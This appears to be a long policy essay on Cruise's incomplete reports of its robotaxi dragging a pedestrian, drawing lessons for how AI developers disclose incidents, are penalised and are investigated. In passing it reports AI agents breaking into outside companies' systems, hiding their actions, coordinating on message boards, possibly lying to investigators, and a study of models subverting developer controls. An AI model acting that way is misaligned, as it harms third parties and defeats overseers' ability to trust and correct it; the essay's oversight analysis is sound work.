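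Nobody has settled which video played at the DMV briefing. Most of the Cruise attendees who remembered said it was the full video, but one agreed with the DMV that it wasn't. Just after the meeting, Wood apologised to a colleague for "bandwidth issues", which suggests he had trouble playing something. Cruise's security staff examined his computer and found that he had the full video and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they couldn't tell which file he had opened.

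On 10 October the officials asked for nine camera views, and on 13 October one of them complained that a six-camera recording was not what they had seen. So they had probably watched at least the start of the full nine-view video, though they could have heard about the nine views from the other agency. If the video froze before the second movement, that would be fairly consistent with what both sides remember.

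Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Its strongest point is that Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video on the first day and played it to three city agencies that afternoon. Cruise would probably not have shared the video with officials who talk to the DMV if it had wanted to hide the dragging from the DMV.

That argument rules out a company-wide plan to hide the footage, but it is much less relevant to what individual employees did once they realised that officials had missed the dragging. One witness recalled a colleague saying after the DMV briefing, "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". Another had heard that someone said "we dodged a bullet". These accounts are second-hand, and Quinn Emanuel argues that relief afterwards does not prove an intention beforehand. But the duty to inform the DMV continued after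 the call, and an employee who knew that officials had missed the worst fact and said nothing chose to leave them uninformed.

Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview any regulators. *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that two people who attended management meetings recalled the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, telling staff that Cruise had to stand up to regulators the way Elon Musk does. It also reports, from documents seen by Bloomberg, that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. The government affairs team wrote its first summary at 12:24 a.m., before it knew about the dragging, so Cruise's fault lay less in the initial omission than in leaving those messages uncorrected.

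In November 2024 Cruise admitted more than its law firm had. It entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company meets certain conditions. Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

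The admission is hard to reconcile with an account that blames bad internet and confusion, but it is narrower than it may appear. It covers only the written report to NHTSA, not what happened at the DMV. Its three verbs are alternatives, so it could rest on "influence" alone, which covers far more than hiding something. A company facing prosecution also has strong reasons to settle. In the admission's favor, the prosecutors saw privileged documents and interviewed witnesses, and Quinn Emanuel described its own findings as provisional.

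Cruise therefore withheld the dragging from the press, because its leaders discussed it and decided to leave it out. NHTSA received the footage about three hours after its briefing began, so Cruise did not withhold that, but it is fair to say that Cruise withheld the explanation that should have come with it. The DMV case falls somewhere between these two. Cruise probably tried to show the department the dragging, but then left it uninformed for days after Cruise staff had reason to doubt that anyone had seen it.

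### Rules for a candid briefing

A briefing should begin with the worst fact the company knows. Cruise could have begun its briefing by saying, "After our car hit her, it drove about 20 feet with her underneath." Saying this would have taken five seconds and would not have required a good video connection. If Wood had said it at 11:30, the argument over which video he played would barely matter.

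People under pressure will judge which facts matter in a way that favours their company, so they need a test for identifying the worst one. A good test is to ask which fact the officials would be angriest to learn from someone else. For the DMV, that was obviously the dragging.

Staff should also say which statements they have confirmed, which they only believe, and when they will next report. Cruise's NHTSA team had prepared a very similar statement. If asked why the car moved, they planned to say that they had done some preliminary analysis and were looking into it further. This was a good answer, but nobody asked the question, so they never gave it.

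A company that shows regulators a recording should also tell them what happened. It should send the file before the meeting, have someone describe the events as the recording plays, and ask at the end whether everyone saw the important part. Wood was supposed to give a "walkthrough" for NHTSA but offered only an overview. When he did talk officials through the crash on 16 October, one of them told Cruise that his account was as helpful as the video.

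Every agency should get the same written summary, even if the discussion afterwards differs. The people who gave the briefings should compare notes the same day. At Cruise, they would have learned from a ten-minute call at four o'clock that three city agencies had asked about the dragging and no other agency had.

For a frontier developer, the equivalent of Cruise's video is the transcript of a model's run, which is even harder to understand without an explanation. A regulator who receives thousands of logged actions may not find the one that did the damage, and the model's commentary may wrongly describe a real company's database as part of an exercise. A developer that hands over the full log without pointing out a break-in has technically disclosed it but told the regulator very little. The covering note should identify the organisation whose systems the model entered, what the model took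 or changed, and the log lines that record this.

The worst fact about an incident may also be something people did. For example, OpenAI's first announcement of the Hugging Face break-in left out the earlier alerts and how staff had responded to them. Hugging Face and the public needed to know about these nearly as much as about the intrusion, because they showed that the company's safeguards had failed before the attack began. If the people who wrote the announcement didn't yet know about the alerts, they could have said they were still checking for earlier warnings.

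### Cruise's narrative, rewritten

Here is how Cruise could have filled in the form on the afternoon of 3 October, using only what its staff already knew:

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the lane of a driverless Cruise car travelling south on 5th Street. The Nissan's driver left the scene. Seconds after the first collision, the Cruise car braked just before hitting her, ran over her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Cruise believes the car was trying to pull over, but has not confirmed why. The pedestrian was seriously injured.

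This version still mentions the Nissan. Cruise's leaders had a legitimate grievance about news stories that blamed only their car, and the third sentence addresses it. But this version doesn't use the other driver's conduct as a reason to leave out what the Cruise car did.

In the account it gave the CPUC two weeks later, Cruise wrote that the car "biased rightward" and "made contact with the pedestrian". An engineer would understand these phrases, but they make a serious injury sound minor. "Minimal risk condition" is worse, because readers who don't know the term will assume that the car did something cautious. "Ran over" and "trapped underneath" are accurate, and anyone can understand them.

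The last sentence separates what the car did from why it did it. Wood's theory that morning was that the system had treated the collision as minor and pulled over as designed. Exponent later found a more complicated explanation, involving a misjudged impact and a faulty map. The rewritten sentence would still have been accurate, but a report that stated Wood's theory as fact would have needed correcting.

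A frontier developer can report an AI incident in the same order. It should say what the model did and to whom, what harm followed, what led up to the incident, and only then what the company thinks the model was doing. California's SB 53 requires less than this.

### Who signs the report

Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer, together with a regulatory lawyer, review and approve every accident report before Cruise files it. It also advised the company to amend reports promptly as it learns more. Cruise accepted all the recommendations and created the post of chief safety officer.

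Two signatures are a clear improvement on the old arrangement, in which a lawyer and the director of communications, whose job was the company's image, approved the report and no engineer had to read it. An engineer who had plotted the car's movements that morning would probably have asked why the narrative stopped halfway through them.

But approval alone would not have fixed Cruise's first report, because the draft went to a lawyer who already knew about the dragging. She may have skimmed it between meetings or agreed with the narrow reading of the form. Either way, a general request to look over a draft was too weak. Each signer should have to confirm a specific statement, such as "I have read the current record of facts, and this report leaves out nothing important that counts against the company."

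Quinn Emanuel also thought that lawyers and government affairs staff should be mainly responsible for disclosure, because an engineer like Wood has no training in it. This is only partly convincing. Wood should not have been left to handle four briefings on a poor home connection, but he had discovered the dragging, and the lawyers on those calls were as silent as he was. It would be better to make the engineer responsible for whether the account is complete and the lawyer for whether it meets the legal requirement, and to let either of them stop a filing.

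The number of signers should stay at two, because two people can check eighty words quickly and four could well miss the one-day deadline.

### Correcting without being asked

A company should send a correction as soon as it discovers that an earlier account was materially wrong or incomplete, and within a day at the latest. Cruise reached that point shortly after noon on 3 October, when engineers showed senior leaders a chart of the car's movements. Quinn Emanuel found that the government affairs staff should have contacted NHTSA and the DMV then. The correction would have been less than two hours late, and Cruise had not yet filed its first written report.

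A correction has to be easy to spot. Cruise's report of 3 November added one sentence to a narrative that the agency had already read twice. A better correction would begin by stating the error: "Our reports of 3 and 10 October left out that the car drove about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath. Cruise staff knew this before we filed the first report."

The second sentence is the more valuable of the two, though lawyers will resist it, because a regulator needs to know whether the company lacked the information or failed to pass it on. A company that lacked the information needs better sensors or more thorough searches, while one that had it needs to change how it prepares its reports.

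Corrections should also go to everyone who received the original, including reporters. On the morning of 3 October, Cruise's leaders considered amending their public statement but decided that they would "lose credibility" by editing it. A correction might have hurt their credibility in the short run, and it would probably have brought another day of bad headlines. But they were weighing that embarrassment against the hope that nobody would find out, when several public agencies were about to watch the video.

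SB 53 makes amendments optional, but an AI developer should treat them as compulsory. It should check each follow-up report against its full record of the incident to avoid the mistake Cruise's paralegal made. It should also correct errors that made it look worse than it deserved, because officials will trust its unflattering corrections more readily if they see that it corrects every error.

### Unreliable early facts and the risk of lawsuits

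One serious objection to disclosing quickly is that early facts are unreliable, so a company that speaks quickly will spread mistakes. On the night of the crash, the fire department's statement left out the Nissan, and Cruise's press team wrongly announced that its car had come to a complete stop. AI incidents are at least as confusing. Anthropic had to take back its first explanation of why its models had attacked real companies.

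These reasons justify labeling guesses as guesses, but not leaving out something the company has already established. By the time Cruise met NHTSA, the dragging was among the better-supported facts about the crash, because the remote assistance data, the full video and the photographs from the street all agreed. The facts Cruise readily volunteered, such as its car's lack of fault, were less certain.

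The objection is stronger for causes, because an early theory about why a system failed can mislead regulators and the company's own engineers. In its first report, a company should therefore describe the event fully but include little about the cause, even when its first theory is flattering.

The other objection is that an injured person's lawyer may well quote the company's admissions in a lawsuit. The company's own lawyers are right to warn about this, but the risk is manageable if the report describes conduct without assigning blame. The rewritten narrative records where the car went, which the car's cameras had recorded anyway, and does not concede that Cruise was negligent.

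Staying silent also did very little to protect Cruise. The morning after the crash, one of its engineers pointed out that outsiders could work out what had happened just by comparing the clip Cruise was showing with social media videos of where the car had ended up.

An AI developer's incident may never come to light in this way. If a model copies a company's files and the company never notices, the developer's report may be the only thing that could lead to a lawsuit, so staying silent could save the developer money. The argument for reporting anyway is that the people whose files or passwords the model took can't protect themselves until someone tells them. That is also a strong argument for requiring the report by law, since a developer that reports voluntarily may bear costs that a less scrupulous competitor avoids.

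## Penalties for withholding and rewards for candour

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines for omitting from its accounts of the San Francisco crash that its car had dragged a pedestrian. That was less than the company lost on a typical day. Losing its driverless permits did far more damage. Frontier AI developers have no such permit to lose, so a similar omission would probably do them much less harm.

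### What Cruise lost

| Date | Consequence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | Unsafe driving and misrepresentation |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall of 950 driving systems | The software fault |
| November and December 2023 | The chief executive and another founder resign, and Cruise dismisses nine executives | The response to the crash |
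| 14 December 2023 | Cruise announces that it is cutting 24 percent of its staff | The halted business |
| 20 June 2024 | The CPUC accepts a payment of $112,500 | Incomplete information |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA imposes a $1.5 million penalty | Two incomplete reports |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors obtain a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement | A false report |
| 10 December 2024 | General Motors (GM) stops funding the robotaxi business | Cost and competition, according to GM |

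Not everything in the table was a punishment for withholding. The recall dealt with the software fault. According to SFist's *Cruise fined $112,500 by CPUC over pedestrian dragging incident* (2024), Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, but that payment settled her claim over the crash.

The California DMV's suspension had no fixed length. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, but it could not get its driverless permits back until it satisfied the department that it had corrected the deficiencies. It could request a hearing within five days, but under the DMV's order a request would not lift the suspension in the meantime. By 27 October Cruise had paused its driverless cars in every city.

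The DMV objected to the car's driving as well as to Cruise's silence, so it might have suspended Cruise even if the company had been completely candid. That suspension would probably have been shorter, because Cruise fixed the software in about a month but was going to need much longer to regain the DMV's trust. Its recall filing of 2 November described an update that would have kept the car still after the impact.

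The dismissed executives included the chief operating officer, the chief legal officer and two leaders of government affairs (Lynch, 2023, *Cruise jettisons 9 more executives as the fallout widens*). The next day, Cruise laid off about 900 of its 3,800 employees, mostly in commercial operations, according to Shepardson of Reuters. Most of those laid off probably had nothing to do with briefing regulators.

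### Three fines for one omission

Cruise first offered the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) $75,000. A CPUC judge asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, which is $7,500 for each of the 15 days before it gave the agency the full details, and Cruise raised its offer to that amount. Claims Journal (2024) called this the maximum the CPUC could impose, but that seems true under only one section of the state's utilities code. The judge had also mentioned two other sections, and Shepardson had reported a possible fine of $1.5 million.

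NHTSA can count each day of a reporting failure as a separate violation. Cruise left its first report uncorrected for 31 days and its second for 23. At the current maximum of $27,874 a day, 54 days come to about $1.5 million, the amount Cruise paid. This may be a coincidence, because the consent order does not explain the figure. Still, a penalty that grows daily gives a company a reason to correct its report quickly. At that rate, correcting the first report after one day would have kept the penalty under $28,000.

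The consent order also put Cruise under closer supervision for at least two years. Every 90 days, Cruise had to meet with NHTSA, with GM present, and report its mileage by zip code, software updates, known traffic violations and progress against its own safety benchmarks. In return, NHTSA released Cruise from further civil penalties over its past crash reports, but kept its investigation of the driving system open.

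The deferred prosecution agreement that settled the criminal case required Cruise to pay a fine, cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. If Cruise broke the agreement within three years, prosecutors could take the charge to trial, and they would already have the company's admission.

The three fines totalled $2,112,500. TFLcar's *GM's Cruise Robotaxi Unit Fires 9 Executives, Cuts One-Quarter of Its Workforce* (2023) reports that Cruise lost more than $700 million in the third quarter of 2023, or roughly the total of the fines every seven hours.

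### Why GM closed the robotaxi business

GM ended its funding less than four weeks after the criminal settlement. GM (2024) cited an increasingly competitive market and the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand, but did not mention the crash. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

Those reasons are believable. Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 on less than $500 million in revenue, according to Krisher (2024), in *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. Ford had closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, two years earlier because it expected profit to be years away, even though Argo had no comparable scandal.

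But the disclosure failure made both of GM's problems worse. GM cut Cruise's spending after the crash, and Cruise's driverless service stayed off the road while Waymo expanded. Mathews (2024) reported in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* that GM had said it would relaunch the service until the day it announced the end of funding, and that Cruise was testing again in Houston and other cities. If Cruise had returned to San Francisco in early 2024, it would have had a stronger case for another year of funding.

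The omission therefore probably brought the closure forward, but it is hard to say by how much. GM might well have given up on robotaxis eventually, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole $10 billion to an incomplete briefing.

### Who paid for the Tempe crash

Uber settled privately with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the Tempe crash. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that he had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

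Uber faced no criminal charge after its car killed someone, while Cruise was charged for filing a false report after its car injured someone. The difference partly reflects a sensible principle of rewarding candour, since Uber gave the NTSB comprehensive data. But Arizona also required so little reporting that Uber had few duties to break.

The NTSB found failings throughout Uber's safety organisation, yet the only person convicted was the test operator in the driver's seat. She deserved some of the blame, but an employee who expects to take all of it will be reluctant to give investigators a full account, which may be the best evidence of what the company did wrong.

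### Joseph Sullivan and personal liability

Executives can be criminally convicted for hiding an incident, as a different Uber case shows. In 2016 hackers stole the personal details of 57 million Uber customers and the licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over a 2014 breach. Joseph Sullivan, the chief security officer, had made presentations to the FTC, given sworn testimony and approved statements about the company's data security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cases of Ex-Uber Officer, SolarWinds Offer Data Security Lessons*.

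Sullivan did not tell the FTC about the new breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, and had them sign confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The breach became public in 2017, after Uber replaced its chief executive.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and actively concealing it. He received three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. McKeown's opinion for the appeals court, *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), upheld the conviction in March 2025, and the court refused to rehear the case that November. Sullivan then asked the Supreme Court to review it and was still seeking review in June 2026, according to MLex's *Former Uber security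 chief pushes for US Supreme Court review of conviction* (2026).

Personal liability deters executives in a way that corporate fines do not, because they have to serve a sentence such as probation themselves, whereas shareholders can pay a company's fine. The executives at Cruise lost their jobs, but prosecutors announced charges only against the company.

The charges in the Sullivan case would not apply to every executive who stays silent about an incident. Obstruction required a federal proceeding, which in that case was the FTC's investigation, and an AI developer that hides a break-in is usually not under investigation. Misprision requires a felony by someone else, and a model that breaks into a company by itself probably cannot commit one. The charge against Cruise fits AI developers more closely because it concerned a false record, but it would apply only to a developer that had filed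 a record.

### When withholding pays

A company that thinks only about money will be tempted to withhold a fact when disclosing it would cost more than the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss if discovered. Suppose disclosure would cost $20 million in lost business, legal fees and delays. The table shows how unlikely discovery would have to be for withholding to look cheaper.

| Loss if discovered | Withholding looks cheaper when the chance of discovery is |
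|---|---|
| $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation | Anything, even 100 percent |
| $2.1 million, Cruise's fines | Anything, even 100 percent |
| $100 million | Below 20 percent |
| $1 billion, a rough value for a lost permit | Below 2 percent |

The $1 billion is the annual revenue that GM had planned for Cruise to reach by 2025. It is a crude measure of the permit's value, since Cruise might never have reached that revenue or made a profit on it. But even if the permit was worth only a tenth of that, losing it would have cost nearly fifty times as much as the fines.

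By this calculation, Cruise's silence was a mistake even on selfish grounds. Discovery was almost certain once NHTSA had the full video, and Cruise had a very valuable permit to lose. Its leaders either misjudged the odds or never considered them. Larger penalties would not have prevented an omission by an employee who didn't know about the dragging or thought the form didn't require mentioning it, but they can give a board reason to pay in advance for the people and procedures that prevent such mistakes.

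For AI developers the chance of discovery is lower, because a victim may never notice the intrusion. If that chance is 10 percent and disclosure costs $20 million, a developer saves money by disclosing only if being discovered would cost it more than $200 million. At the same 10 percent chance, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million has an expected cost of $100,000, and a serious internal investigation could easily cost more. SB 53 probably did not require developers to report most of the known 2026 break-ins, in which case they risked no fine for not reporting them.

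These numbers don't account for conscience. Many people at AI companies would disclose an incident regardless of the consequences, but the law also has to get developers to disclose when their leaders otherwise would not.

### What could take the permit's place

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the large developers it can fine. A developer could commit several violations in one incident, but it would take 200 for the fines to reach the $200 million in the example.

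The EU's penalties come much closer. A developer with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to 3 percent of it, or $300 million, for breaching its duties under the AI Act. The European Commission can also restrict a general-purpose model's availability or order its withdrawal from the EU market. For a developer with many European customers, this is the closest existing equivalent to the DMV's suspension, though the Commission has no long record of using the power.

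Customers can impose a similar penalty by contract. A bank or government department could require its AI supplier to report any unauthorised entry into a third party's systems, and reserve the right to cancel if the supplier hides one. This would not need a new law, but it depends on customers having a realistic alternative, and a victim with no contract would benefit only indirectly.

A US state or Congress could also give an AI regulator a narrow power of suspension. Just as the DMV still let Cruise test with a safety driver, the regulator could stop a developer from running models with reduced safeguards on any internet-connected system, while allowing the same tests on isolated machines. The suspension would end when the developer had corrected its account of the incident, searched for similar incidents and shown that its controls worked.

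A regulator with few technical staff could misuse the power to suspend a developer, and political leaders might use it against a company they disliked. A suspended developer should get written reasons and a quick hearing. The DMV has to provide a hearing within 21 days of a request, which seems a reasonable limit for AI as well. The regulator should also be able to suspend a developer only for a material omission or a continuing danger, because few developers would report an incident if the report alone could get them suspended.

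### Whether punishment teaches silence

Any penalty can also discourage other companies from looking for problems and disclosing them. A developer that watches a competitor suffer after an incident may decide to write less down, search fewer transcripts and send every question to its lawyers. Fear of punishment kept American pilots from confiding in the FAA in the 1970s. Sullivan's conviction could make security chiefs just as guarded, although the jury convicted him of hiding a breach, not of failing to prevent one.

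Lowering the cost of disclosure, like raising penalties, gives companies more reason to disclose, and it works especially well when discovery is unlikely. At a 10 percent chance of discovery, cutting the cost of disclosure by one dollar has the same effect as adding ten dollars to the penalty. If leniency reduced that cost from $20 million to $5 million, the loss on discovery would need to exceed only $50 million, instead of $200 million, for disclosure to be the cheaper choice.

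U.S. federal prosecutors already offer leniency to companies that report their own misconduct. Under the Department of Justice's self-disclosure policy, a company that does so, cooperates fully and meets the other conditions can expect not to be prosecuted. It can qualify even if a whistleblower went to the department first, provided the company reports within 120 days of receiving that whistleblower's internal report. Full cooperation requires disclosing all relevant facts that legal privilege does not protect, including facts about the individuals involved.

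An AI law could copy the principle, but 120 days is far too long when stolen passwords may still work. The policy also concerns crimes, and many AI incidents will not be crimes. A regulator would need its own version that gives full credit for a report made within the legal deadline and much less for one made after an outsider finds the incident.

Cruise told the government about its internal investigation and offered to cooperate only after learning that the government had opened its own. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California still counted the offer as timely, and credited Cruise with investigating thoroughly, publishing the findings, pointing out facts prosecutors would want to know, sharing some privileged documents and making witnesses available. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* also linked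 the agreement to this cooperation.

Prosecutors were right to reward Cruise's cooperation, because the published findings are the main reason outsiders know how its disclosures went wrong. But a company could learn from the case that it can withhold a fact, wait to see whether anyone notices, and cooperate if someone does. To discourage that, the credit for reporting before discovery has to be much larger than the credit for cooperating afterwards.

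Prosecutors also credited Cruise with ensuring that employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. Removing people who knowingly misled an agency is reasonable, but crediting dismissals gives companies a reason to blame someone junior and employees a reason to keep quiet. Cruise's later layoffs had already made some witnesses harder to interview. A regulator should give more credit for keeping witnesses available and fixing the procedure than for the number of people dismissed.

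Developers should also face no penalty for honest mistakes in early reports if they label uncertain facts as uncertain and correct each mistake within a day of discovering it. Under that rule, Cruise could have avoided a penalty for first telling reporters that its car had stopped immediately, but not for repeating the claim once its leaders knew it was false.

Finally, a developer should pay more for hiding an incident than for having one. All three of Cruise's fines were for incomplete or false information, not for the crash itself. If a developer reports an AI break-in on time, the regulator could normally charge only the cost of repairing the harm. If the developer knowingly withholds it, the penalty could be a percentage of turnover that rises each day until the developer files a correction.

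Penalty reductions for prompt reporting should exclude developers that keep having the same incident. Otherwise, a careless developer could treat each report as permission to carry on. The FAA's refusal to waive penalties for recent repeat offenders is a useful model. An AI regulator could withdraw the reduction from a developer that promised to fix a fault and failed to do so. Early reporting also should not reduce what a developer owes its victims, because they suffer the same damage whether or not the developer is honest about it.

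## Letting outsiders investigate

Penalties and leniency both depend on someone establishing what a company knew and when. Outsiders have done this on very different terms. The NTSB used its own legal powers to investigate the Tempe crash, Cruise hired a law firm, and AI developers have invited in research groups, some for a few days and some for months.

### The NTSB and its party system

The NTSB chooses which road crashes to investigate, can subpoena records and witnesses, and publishes its findings without needing a company's consent. Its regulations, quoted at the front of the Tempe report, describe its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties".

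The ban on using the board's reports in damages suits covers the finding of probable cause, but lawyers can still use investigators' factual reports. The ban doesn't apply to criminal trials. Arizona prosecutors charged Uber's operator in 2020, the year after the board named her inattention as the probable cause. Still, a company can cooperate knowing that an injured person's lawyer can't use the board's conclusions as evidence in a damages suit.

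The NTSB can't employ experts on every machine that might crash, so it invites organisations whose people or products were involved to supply technical staff, who help investigators read the data and check the facts. It calls this the party system. A party may not send lawyers or insurers. It can submit its own proposed findings but takes no part in the board's analysis, and it may not release information about the investigation without the board's permission.

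The NTSB has enforced its rule on publicity. In April 2018 it removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published information that the board had not yet vetted. Tesla said it had withdrawn. A similar rule would have stopped Cruise from playing reporters a clip that ended before its car dragged the pedestrian. But the system unfairly lets the manufacturer take part in an investigation while excluding people who are claiming damages.

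The board's recommendations after Tempe had much less effect than its findings. The board wanted NHTSA to make self-assessments mandatory, but in 2021 NHTSA instead required companies to report crashes. It asked Arizona to have experts review applications before granting permits, but the state's 2021 law on automated vehicles still relied mainly on companies' written statements. It also asked Uber to finish its safety management system, but Uber sold its self-driving unit with years of that work left.

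The NTSB can only publicise a refusal; it cannot change the rule. Its letters to Arizona and Uber asked for a response within 90 days and warned that it would treat any reply marked confidential as no reply.

### The law firm that Cruise hired

The NTSB did not investigate the San Francisco crash, so the fullest public account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise hired the firm on 25 October 2023, the day after the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, to examine what the company had told officials. According to the report Cruise filed, the firm had unlimited access to the company's employees and documents.

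Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its disclosures to regulators, did not interview any regulators, although the central dispute was over what they had seen and heard. The firm also left the review of the cars' safety to engineers. The NTSB, by contrast, traced the Tempe crash from the software back to how Uber managed risk.

Cruise did not publish the report entirely by choice. The report is marked as privileged, but on 12 January 2024 a CPUC judge directed Cruise to attach it to a settlement motion due by 30 January. Cruise released it five days early. It quotes executives' private messages and names many of the people who knew about the dragging, which is far more than companies usually reveal. Regulators, prosecutors and competitors could see how the briefings had gone wrong. A company will not produce a report like this if it expects to publish only flattering findings.

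The report's finding on intent needs more care than its timeline because it includes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the evidence "does not establish" that anyone at Cruise set out to mislead regulators, which could be true simply because proof is hard to find. The second is that Cruise intended to disclose the dragging by playing the video. This claim rests heavily on interviews with employees who had good reason to say they meant to disclose it. Some documents also support it, but Cruise's later admission in the criminal case makes it hard to accept without qualification.

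### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about the terms they worked under.

OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered topics such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the incident. That question was fair, but its answer could spread the blame.

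The researchers' scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for repairs. It also excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the damage to OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The researchers could therefore study what the agents did, but not why staff had let the tests continue after the June alert. Quinn Emanuel had roughly the opposite brief at Cruise, where it studied how Cruise's people had acted and left the technical study of the self-driving car to others.

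OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and shared a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the researchers from running the kind of replay that overturned Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents.

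Because of the volume of material, the team had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR also disclosed that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had this concern. METR stands by its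 findings, and its candour makes them easier to trust.

Politicians soon objected to the limits. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry with 16 questions and a demand for records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Fortune (2026) cited Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

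### Evaluators who stay in the building

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The arrangement began in October with six people from METR, who have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks.

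METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms are much better than the ones METR had at OpenAI in August.

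Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. He also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. His article came out a month before the detailed terms, but most of it still applies. The bank comparison is weakest on revocation, since a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

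Funding for evaluators raises a similar problem. Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic is right, because although Accenture is too large to depend on one client, a small evaluator in the same position might worry about losing the contract.

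OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access. In November the company signed agreements with four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he thought OpenAI had chosen good assessors and gave it credit for acting voluntarily.

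Anthropic's arrangement covers incidents, at least on paper. Amodei listed reporting them among the evaluators' duties, and METR's published assessments are to include them. OpenAI's arrangement mostly covers other work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. The study includes models in use inside OpenAI, so the team might well come across an incident, but investigating one properly could require a new agreement. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what it could not examine.

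Unlike the NTSB, which arrives after a crash, an evaluator already on site, such as someone from METR, could ask for a copy of a compromised server before staff rebuilt it. Nobody made such a request when OpenAI cleared its agents' message board in July.

| | NTSB | Quinn Emanuel at Cruise | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
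| **Who appoints it** | Congress created it; it chooses its road cases | Cruise and General Motors | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| **What it can compel** | Records and testimony | Nothing; Cruise opened its files | Nothing; OpenAI supplied data on request | Nothing; broad access by agreement | Nothing; access within an agreed scope |
| **Who controls publication** | The board | The clients, until a judge ordered filing | METR, but OpenAI could redact non-public facts | METR, with narrow redactions | The assessors, with redactions and possible delays |
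| **Use in damages suits** | Law bars the board's report | No special bar | No special bar | No special bar | No special bar |

### Proposals for an AI accident investigator

In September 2026, Arnold and Llerena, who had criticised the state reporting laws earlier that summer, called for a federal body modelled on the NTSB to investigate serious AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* sets out their plan. The body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. It could open an investigation only after a defined trigger and would have to stay within that incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would take the lead.

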